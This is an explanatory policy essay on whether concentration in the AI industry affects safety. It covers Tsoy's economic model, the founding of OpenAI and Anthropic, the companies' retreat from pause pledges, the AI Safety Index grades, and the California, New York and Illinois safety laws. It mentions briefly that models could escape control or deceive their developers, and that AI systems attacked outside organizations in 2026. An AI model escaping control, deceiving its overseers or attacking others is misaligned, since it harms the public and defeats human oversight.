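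According to Scientific American, the inquiry found that TEPCO and the nuclear regulators had ignored legal requirements to put safety rules into practice. Both knew the plant needed structural reinforcement to meet new guidelines. Instead of ordering the work, the regulators said TEPCO should take action "autonomously."

TEPCO was not racing anyone, so the threat of being overtaken can't explain the delay. Reinforcement would still have cost money, and the regulator did not force the company to spend it. Critics of concentration worry about this situation, in which a dominant company decides for itself how much to spend on safety. The prospect of a huge private loss did not change TEPCO's behavior either. After the accident, the company survived only because the government rescued it.

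But one accident can't show that monopoly was the cause. The American utilities that kept their reactors also faced little competition, and none of them had a comparable disaster in the years Hausman studied. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the Japanese inquiry, blamed cultural traits he considered specific to Japan. Fukushima is stronger evidence against relying on a company to supervise itself than against monopoly itself.

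American data also suggest that close oversight matters. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of how the United States licensed its reactors, found that reactors with longer operating-license reviews later had fewer reportable safety events. The pattern held after adjusting for many other differences between reactors. Longer reviews might have made plants safer, but the companies that went through them could also have differed in ways the data missed.

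### A model of safety spending on AI

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI in a theoretical model. One company provides a language model, and several client firms build competing products on it. The clients could be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. The paper assumes that only the clients suffer from such accidents, through fines or a damaged reputation.

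The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each client then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much training to add, and chooses how much to sell. More training reduces a client's accident costs, but each additional unit of training helps less than the last.

Tsoy's first main result is that competing clients generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. That business benefits the client but not the industry as a whole, so clients that coordinated their safety spending would spend less.

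This does not mean that adding competitors always makes products safer. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to invented values: the clients' products are moderately similar, accident costs halve when safety training doubles, and the provider does only a small part of the training. Each figure is the amount of safety training behind a product, scaled so that the amount two competing clients choose is 100.

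| Number of competing clients | Training they choose | Training that would maximize industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

Competing clients exceed the industry's preferred level of safety training in every row, and the gap grows with the number of clients. But each product gets less training when there are more clients, because each client sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents. With enough clients, the provider can reverse this decline, because the same training benefits more firms and the provider can charge them all.

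The second result is that the provider may spend too little on safety because it has to share the benefit with its clients. If it can capture half of the benefit through subscription fees, and doubling the benefit takes four times as much training, it will do about a quarter of the training that would maximize the industry's profit.

Clients make up for this shortfall as long as they still do some training themselves, although it costs them more than it would have cost the provider. They could not do this for every danger. If a model could escape its developer's control, for example, a travel agency could do nothing to make it safe. The incentives of the providers, which in this market are the frontier developers, matter most for that kind of risk.

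Tsoy limits the analysis to lesser harms, such as toxic output and bad advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophes. The main model has only one provider, so it doesn't show whether five frontier developers would be more careful than two. In the model, minimum safety standards and higher fines both increase spending on safety. Very strict rules could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy counts this as a drawback, but it might be the right outcome if the product threatened people outside the market.

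### Where the comparison breaks down

Airlines have had enough accidents for researchers to look for patterns. Yet Rose's main analysis covered nearly 1,000 accidents and found only a borderline result. When she compared the ten years before deregulation with the years after it, her estimates became too imprecise to be conclusive. Researchers can't study existential catastrophes this way, because none has happened and nobody would be able to learn from one.

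Researchers could study minor failures instead, as Hausman did. She could not measure the risk of a meltdown, so she assumed that plants with fewer fires and unplanned shutdowns were also less likely to have one. That is plausible because a reactor malfunction can be the first step toward a meltdown. It is less clear that reducing a chatbot's everyday errors makes a more capable system from the same developer less likely to escape control. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first *International AI Safety Report* from the field of system safety, argues that reliability and safety are connected but not the same. A system could reliably do what someone asks and still be dangerous because the request was harmful.

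Insurance also works differently for nuclear accidents than for existential risks. American law requires nuclear operators to have cover from both private insurers and an industry-funded scheme. Dubin and Rothwell, in *Preparing for the Improbable*, argued that operators of riskier reactors should pay higher premiums, to give them a reason to make their plants safer. Insurers can charge for the risk of a limited accident in much the same way, but they could not pay claims after human extinction, so no premium could reflect the full cost of that risk.

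The share of the harm that falls on the company varies even within the nuclear industry. Dubin and Rothwell noted that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 could cost the plant's owner more than it cost the public, so the owner had a strong reason to prevent such an accident. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986, by contrast, did enormous damage outside the plant. In a worldwide AI catastrophe, far more of the harm would fall on people outside the company responsible.

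Outsiders can also put pressure on an airline more easily than on an AI developer. Rose pointed out that passengers, employees and insurers all have reasons to monitor an airline's safety and penalize it for spending too little. People know when a plane has crashed and which airline was flying it, and passengers can switch to another airline. The victims of an AI disaster might never have used the system that harmed them, and outsiders might not learn of a danger in time to object.

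One part of the nuclear experience could still apply to AI. American reactor owners could lose money without a meltdown, because a regulator could close an unsafe plant and stop its income. A regulator with the power to take a dangerous AI model off the market could create a similar incentive for safety before any catastrophe. This would work only if the regulator could recognize the danger and was willing to act against the company. Japan's regulators were unwilling to do so at Fukushima.

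## OpenAI and Anthropic: two companies founded to be safer rivals

When a regulator won't restrain a powerful company, people who distrust that company can still start a rival. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic hoped that adding a more careful developer would make AGI safer. By June 2026 their companies had the two best-scoring AI models, so the idea has been fairly tested.

### OpenAI as a rival to Google

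In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that wanted to build AGI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made this message public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes it.

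Altman proposed a nonprofit that would use AI to strengthen individuals, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest." But under his plan, five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology whenever the right use wasn't obvious. By November, Altman wanted a board that would have to approve the release of anything that might endanger humanity.

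Greg Brockman, another founder, explained the theory in March 2016, writing that many agents with about the same capabilities could "keep any one bad actor in check." A month later, Musk wrote that they had created OpenAI because the power of AI should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person."

The founders had already begun to qualify the openness that was supposed to spread the technology. In January 2016, three weeks after the launch, a correspondent warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, summarized the worry that an unscrupulous person with enough hardware could use published work to build an unsafe system. He didn't dispute it, and replied that it would make sense to "start being less open" as AI came closer. Musk agreed.

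OpenAI was also racing from its first day, and the one competitor its founders worried about at first was DeepMind. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his staff, and OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He called for "a high sense of urgency" and wanted a significant result within six to nine months. He wrote that without the best people, "we will get whipped by Deepmind."

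These emails are good evidence of what the founders feared, but not of what DeepMind intended. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Brockman and Sutskever recalled Musk's concern that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship." Nando de Freitas, who reported to Hassabis at the time, called most of what the emails claim about DeepMind "absolute rubbish," as quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* (2024). He said DeepMind's researchers were simply scientists, and that Musk and the others had abused their openness.

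The founders then came to fear one another. In 2017 Musk wanted to be OpenAI's chief executive as well as a major shareholder. Brockman and Sutskever warned him that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI," in an email quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. The founders had set up OpenAI as a rival to Google, but one person might come to dominate it too.

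The need for money put further pressure on the original plan. In emails that OpenAI published, Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially every year, although he thought AGI would cost less than $10 billion in hardware. Donations on that scale were unlikely. In 2019 OpenAI, which had started with no duty to produce financial returns, set up a for-profit arm to take money from investors who expected a return, so that it could keep up with Google.

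### The 2026 trial

Musk, who had put about $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, sued over this change. He argued that OpenAI had betrayed its mission of developing AI for the good of humanity. Altman and other founders replied that Musk had known about the plans all along.

The trial lasted three weeks, and on May 18, 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours of deliberation. The jurors found only that Musk had missed the three-year filing deadline. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk vowed to appeal (PBS, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

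The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its word, but it does suggest that outsiders cannot easily hold a company to its founding mission. Even a co-founder with enormous resources could not get a ruling on the question, and most people whom AGI might harm would have less chance of getting one.

Musk tried again to create a safer rival in 2023, when he founded xAI. He said that year that an AI built to seek the truth might be the best path to safety. By 2026 xAI was near the bottom of the main independent ranking of safety practices.

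### Anthropic's different bet

After a split inside OpenAI, its former vice president of research, Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues. He told *Fortune* in 2023 that his group had believed more strongly than others at OpenAI that models would keep improving as developers used more computing power. They had also believed more strongly that computing power alone would not give a model good values, so alignment needed work of its own.

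OpenAI's founders wanted to stop one company from controlling AGI. Anthropic justifies its existence less by the need to spread control than by the importance of who leads AI development. It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful developers at the frontier, where they can study the most capable systems and set standards for others. Amodei calls this standard-setting a "race to the top."

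Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to offer Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, and by then OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The delay shows that a private company can pass up a commercial opportunity when it thinks a release would speed up the race, but also that such restraint achieves little once a competitor has gone ahead.

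Together, OpenAI and Anthropic prevented the outcome that Altman and Musk feared in 2015, which was Google controlling frontier AI alone. Whether they also made development safer depends on how well they kept their promises once the race was close.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. This might apply, for example, if the project had a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions.

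In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the clause would reduce the number of teams just when racing is most dangerous. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and safe enough, and a company that believes it is ahead never has to apply the clause. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, OpenAI told journalists in early September 2026 that its latest model amounted to AGI. On that view, no other project had come close to AGI first.

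Later promises allow for rivalry in the opposite way, by letting a company weaken its safeguards if its competitors' are weaker. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI must announce any such change publicly, the overall risk of severe harm must not rise, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

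Google DeepMind had put a similar condition in its Frontier Safety Framework two months earlier. The company reasoned that some precautions do much less for society unless all the relevant developers take them, so its decision to take them might depend on whether others did.

This reasoning works fairly well for misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a pathogen from one company's unguarded model, another company's safeguards prevent less harm. But the reasoning works badly for loss of control, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make a company's own system less likely to escape and, if anything, leaves the world with two dangerous systems instead of one.

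The condition that OpenAI must stay more protective than the other developer also leaves it a lot of room to weaken its safeguards. In a hypothetical case where two companies have safeguards worth 8 out of 10 and a third releases a comparable model with safeguards worth 3, either of the first two could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the third. The requirement that overall risk must not rise is a stronger limit, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has been met.

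Anthropic held out longest. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the recommendations are more demanding. For example, Anthropic recommends that all developers be required to make a strong argument that their models won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

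Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped alone, it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models, and the least careful companies would set the pace. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on AI companies, replied that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause, and wanted them to restore a red line that doesn't depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them with anything durable.

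The critics are right that a pledge to pause matters most when rivals keep going, and Anthropic has now released itself from its pledge in that case. But a promise that depends on rivals still has some value, because such restraint can last in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. The companies would need to know what counts as slowing down and be able to check that it was happening. The Future of Life Institute found no definition of what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide in the companies' 2026 calls for a conditional pause.

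### Are the leaders more careful?

If racing makes companies careless, those in front should be able to take more precautions than those trying to catch up. The *AI Safety Index* allows a rough test of this. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, under 37 indicators in six areas. It used public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey it sent to the companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, using fixed standards instead of ranking the companies against one another. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the area grades.

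The table sets the results beside the capability scores that Epoch AI published for late June.

| Company | Capability score | Overall safety score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 161.0 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 161.3 | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 155.1 | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 154.6 | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
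| Z.ai | 152.7 | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 148.9 | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 149.7 | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not listed | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The eight companies with both scores rank in almost the same order on capability and safety, and no company's two ranks differ by more than one place. On this evidence, the companies just behind the frontier have weaker precautions, which counts against the view that frontier developers are the reckless ones and a wider field would be more careful.

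The pattern may exist partly because a company with more money can hire more safety researchers, and a company with a more capable model has more dangers to test for. But lack of money can't fully explain it, since xAI had the equivalent of more than 600,000 H100 chips in December 2025 and still failed. A comfortable lead can't fully explain it either, because the leading companies were overtaking each other every few weeks.

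The method may also favor the leaders. The index relies mainly on what companies disclose, and the institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice or verify what companies claim. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey and took the top five places. Answering it was one of the 37 indicators, and it also let a company describe precautions it had not published.

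Mistral, a French company that releases open-weight models, came last. It objected that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The four lowest-scoring companies also include the Chinese firms Alibaba and DeepSeek. Chinese developers tend to respond to government rules and draft standards, while American ones publish voluntary policies. The institute gave its reviewers a guide to the Chinese rules to make the comparison fairer, but a guide can't fully correct for this difference.

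Even a perfect index could show only that the leading companies were better than the rest, which is a low bar. The reviewers found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had an explicit strategy for existential safety. They scored these three above the other companies in that area mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers. OpenAI's overall grade fell from the C+ it received in the previous edition, and Anthropic's did not change.

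Anthropic's history also complicates the idea that being in the lead makes a company careful. In September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its models, Anthropic promised to pause. It withdrew the promise in 2026, when it was competing for first place. The promise may simply have been easier to make in 2023, because the capabilities that would have forced a pause were still some way off.

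### What companies copied from each other

Anthropic bet that its example would improve the others, and there is some evidence that it did. It published the first policy of its kind in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a draft in December, and Google DeepMind published its own policy in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write similar policies, and Meta and xAI published theirs in 2025. By mid-2026, five of the nine companies in the index had one.

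Competition only partly explains these frameworks. The governments that hosted the Seoul summit asked for the promises, and laws in California, New York and Illinois now require large developers to publish such frameworks. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies were updating their policies as legal deadlines approached. Of the five companies with frameworks, xAI most clearly copied the form without much of the substance. Its policy sets numerical limits on some risks, but the reviewers found no procedure linking a breach of those limits to release decisions.

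Whistleblowing policies are a smaller example of the same thing. In the index's summer 2025 edition, OpenAI was the only company that had published its full policy, which it did after journalists exposed the restrictive agreements it made departing employees sign. Anthropic has since published one too, in what looks like a race to the top, though bad publicity started it.

Practices that would cost more or give outsiders real power have spread less. No company had run trials with human volunteers to measure how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm. Almost none had an independent review of its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external tests relate to internal use of a model, and it reported finishing some of those tests after a period of broad internal use. A company could therefore be using a dangerous model internally before outsiders have finished testing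 it.

Companies also copied one another in weakening their commitments. Google DeepMind and then OpenAI included conditions about rivals in their frameworks before Anthropic changed its policy. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each reversed earlier bans on military use. They may have been responding more to the same customer than to each other, but a company that kept its ban would have lost contracts to its competitors.

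The previous edition of the index is also evidence against a strong race to the top. The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) described a clear and growing divide between the three leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the companies behind them. If good practice had been spreading quickly, that gap should have been closing. Meta has since risen from sixth place to fourth, but xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh.

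### A resignation from the safer rival

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic in early 2026. He moved partly because Anthropic was known for taking safety seriously, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. On September 8 he resigned and announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives."

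Coxon argued that the companies' safety work is inadequate for the pressure they are under, not that it is fake, according to Stanciuc's summary in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). In his view, researchers see the danger but continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

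In the longer statement that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks to civilization. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the risks well, but were racing to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right, Anthropic's founders did build a company that takes the danger more seriously, but its staff came to treat that seriousness as a reason to race.

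The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct that people at the company believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. He was speaking for himself, and his estimate was not based on a calculation. His admission that Anthropic does not yet have a plan is stronger evidence, because he leads the work and had good reason to present it well.

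Coxon concluded that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, Reporter.gr reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. His experience is unusual because it covers both companies within a year, but one resignation can't show how typical his view is. Thousands of his former colleagues stayed, and some presumably think their company is making things better.

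Sharma and Monalisa, two researchers writing in *The Indian Express*, saw the episode as a failure of oversight. They argued that voters can remove a government and courts can strike down a law, but citizens can't see what happens inside a frontier developer and have little influence over it. They said the public should not have to depend on employees resigning to find out that something may be wrong. Their complaint would apply regardless of how many companies were in the industry.

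### Number of rivals, size of the lead, or private incentives

The number of rivals explains the least of what happened. OpenAI's founders were bidding up salaries and demanding quick results when they had only one competitor in mind. The safety policies don't mention how many other developers there are. One careless rival is enough to trigger OpenAI's condition, and Anthropic's depends on how far ahead the company is. The number still matters, because having more companies makes it more likely that at least one will be careless. But going from nine developers to three would leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the same race.

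The size of the lead fits the timing better. Anthropic held Claude back until a comparable product was on the market. GPT-4 led for almost a year from March 2023, and the major companies wrote their first safety policies during that period or soon after. By the time they loosened those policies, a typical lead lasted about seven weeks. This is only a correlation. The models had also become more powerful and more profitable, so keeping the old promises would have cost more even without a close rival.

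A long lead doesn't seem to be enough, either. In July 2023, when GPT-4 gave OpenAI a longer lead than any developer has had since, the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It disbanded the team the following May, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share.

Some weaknesses in the companies' safeguards have no obvious connection to rivalry. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who besides the executives could stop a release, and Meta's framework gives its board no power over such decisions. A company could fix all of this without slowing down, unless the new overseers objected to something. But its executives would lose some control, mostly for the benefit of people outside the company, and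 that would be true even if the company had no competitors.

Rivalry and private incentives are hard to separate completely, because OpenAI turned to investors to compete. Companies sometimes stop on their own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with parts of their training in the summer of 2026, but only after their systems had attacked outside organizations. On balance, the two foundings suggest that private incentives are the underlying problem and that narrow leads make it worse. The founders' good intentions removed neither. A third group of worried researchers who started a company today would begin further behind than Anthropic did in 2021 and would need far more of investors' money to catch up.

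## Safety laws in US states, and how the leading companies shaped them

OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their safety promises as competition intensified, so the main outside check on them has to come from governments. In the United States, that check has mostly come from California, New York and Illinois. If the argument against concentration is right, a few rich companies should have been able to weaken these states' laws. Legislators and governors dropped several of the strongest provisions after companies lobbied, but OpenAI and Anthropic also came to support some of the laws that passed.

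### California's vetoed bill

In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill aimed at developers of the largest models. It would have required them to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off any model they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. This liability would have addressed the externality directly by making developers pay for more of the harm they caused.

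The state Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. According to Bustamante's summary for a European legal database, Wiener changed the bill in August in response to industry advice. He removed a proposed state division for frontier models and a penalty for perjury, though the bill still created a board to oversee such models. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that the Senate's final vote was 30 to 9 and that OpenAI was among the companies that still opposed the bill.

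Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it was too strict on large models used for basic tasks. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The California Chamber of Commerce, which thanked him for the veto, had warned that the bill would put that position at risk.

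We can't tell how much the lobbying influenced Newsom. His complaint about size seems inconsistent with his signing SB 53 a year later, because that law's main duties apply only to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

SB 53 relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also strengthens protections for employees who report dangers, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic backed the law and OpenAI did not endorse it.

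### New York's law loses its ban

New York's legislators wanted to go further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, would originally have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It would also have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year and barred them from punishing employees for warning the attorney general about such risks.

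Lawmakers removed the audit and the employee protections before passing the bill in June 2025, but kept the ban. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the whole text with language taken almost word for word from SB 53 (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Her stated reason was that the bill placed broad duties on developers without being specific enough (memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

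The industry had also pressed for changes. Alphabet and Meta focused their New York lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Lobbyists argued that companies needed uniform rules across states and negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

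The table compares three versions of the RAISE Act with the law that Illinois passed later.

| | RAISE Act as introduced | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as finalized in 2026 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to developers with | over $100 million spent on computing power for training | over $100 million spent on computing power for training | over $500 million in annual revenue | over $500 million in annual revenue |
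| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | yes | yes | no | no |
| Yearly independent audit | yes | no | no | yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 5% of training costs | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 15% of training costs | $30 million | $3 million | $3 million |

The ban was the most important loss. Under the text the New York State Senate passed, the attorney general could ask a court for an order enforcing the ban. The threat of such an order could have given AI developers the kind of incentive that the threat of closure gives nuclear plant owners. The final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, provides only for fines in its section on violations. The highest fine is $3 million, about what OpenAI plans to spend on computing power every half hour in 2026.

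The definition of a reportable incident also became narrower. The June version covered the theft or escape of a model if this clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Under the final law, a theft counts only if someone dies or is injured, or if it leads to a disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Loss of control has a similar condition. A model that escaped and hurt nobody might therefore go unreported, unless it had deceived its developer in a way that showed a much higher risk of catastrophe.

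The bill's sponsors won some provisions back. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it happened, while California allows 15 days after an incident is confirmed, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). A new state office, funded by fees on developers, will enforce the law and can issue rules. Developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The public won't be able to request these summaries, but officials will learn about some dangers before a model's release. The law takes effect in January 2027.

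### Illinois brings back the audit

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, an AI safety bill, in July 2026. The state House had passed it unanimously, and only five senators opposed it, the Daily Herald reported. The law closely follows California's and New York's but adds a yearly audit for large developers and bars cities and counties from making their own AI rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

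The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to a company's unredacted documents. The company pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The company then publishes the audit report, with redactions to protect trade secrets and security.

The audit's main weakness is that the company sets its own standard. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, not whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) gives an example of a promise that no auditor could test: "we may also solicit external expert input." A developer could pass the audit by promising very little. Illinois at least requires an audit, but like Japan's regulators before Fukushima, it leaves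 the most important decision to the company.

Three trade groups, including NetChoice, opposed the bill, arguing that there were no certified auditors or agreed safety standards yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The NYU center blames industry pressure for the loss of New York's audit requirement, and it may be right. Hochul's rewrite was not the cause, because the requirement was gone before New York's legislature voted.

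In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two bills, backed by OpenAI and Anthropic, that address the shortage of auditors and standards. SB 813 sets out how outside organizations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. The July version of SB 813 included a state commission that would write the assessment standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Standards from a public body could fill the gap in the Illinois audit if they specified what developers must do, as well as how to check whether they have kept their promises.

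### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, and this one didn't stop states from passing more. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois followed in July. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the three states' laws essentially a national framework.

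Congress could still replace the state laws with federal rules. Illinois has prepared for this by letting developers comply with federal rules instead, if those rules are about as strict and include an independent audit. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the public would rely largely on companies' own promises, such as those in the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026.

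### The money on both sides

OpenAI spent $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024, according to the Brennan Center. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have since pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC, or political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future wants rapid AI development and lighter regulation. Its other supporters include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI company Perplexity. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in August 2025 and chose to begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Those four include all three states with frontier AI laws.

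By April 2026 the super PAC and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). One of its targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the big technology companies, compared the super PAC's plans to those of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that spent heavily on negative ads. Attacks like these can discourage other legislators from proposing strict laws even if the target wins.

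On the other side, Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Anthropic gave it $20 million on the condition that the group use the money for educating the public about AI policy and not for electoral politics. The group does not disclose its donors but says they include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

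These figures partly support the claim about rich companies. A few donors can outspend most public-interest groups. But much of the money for lighter regulation comes from venture capitalists, who invest in many AI companies and would still have reason to lobby in a less concentrated industry. Concentration makes lobbying more worthwhile for each company, because one of five developers gets a larger share of the benefit from a weaker law than one of fifty. Trade associations reduce that difference by letting companies split the cost. At least one leading company was also willing to fund opponents of lighter regulation, whereas a monopoly would have had no rival to do so.

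### What 17 experts said about industry influence

Much lobbying happens in private, so for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed people who had seen it up close. They held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups. Most were in the United States, and four of the interviews were with experts on the EU or the UK. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked at a company developing general-purpose AI.

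Wei showed the interviewees a list of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most for AI. The most common answers were:

- **Setting the agenda (15 interviews).** Companies steer officials toward some problems and away from others, for example by arguing that regulation would help China win a race.
- **Advocacy (13).** This covers lobbying, private meetings and dinners.
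- **Influence over academics (10).** University researchers depend on companies for funding and computing power.
- **Managing information (9).** Companies withhold facts about their models and publicize favorable examples.
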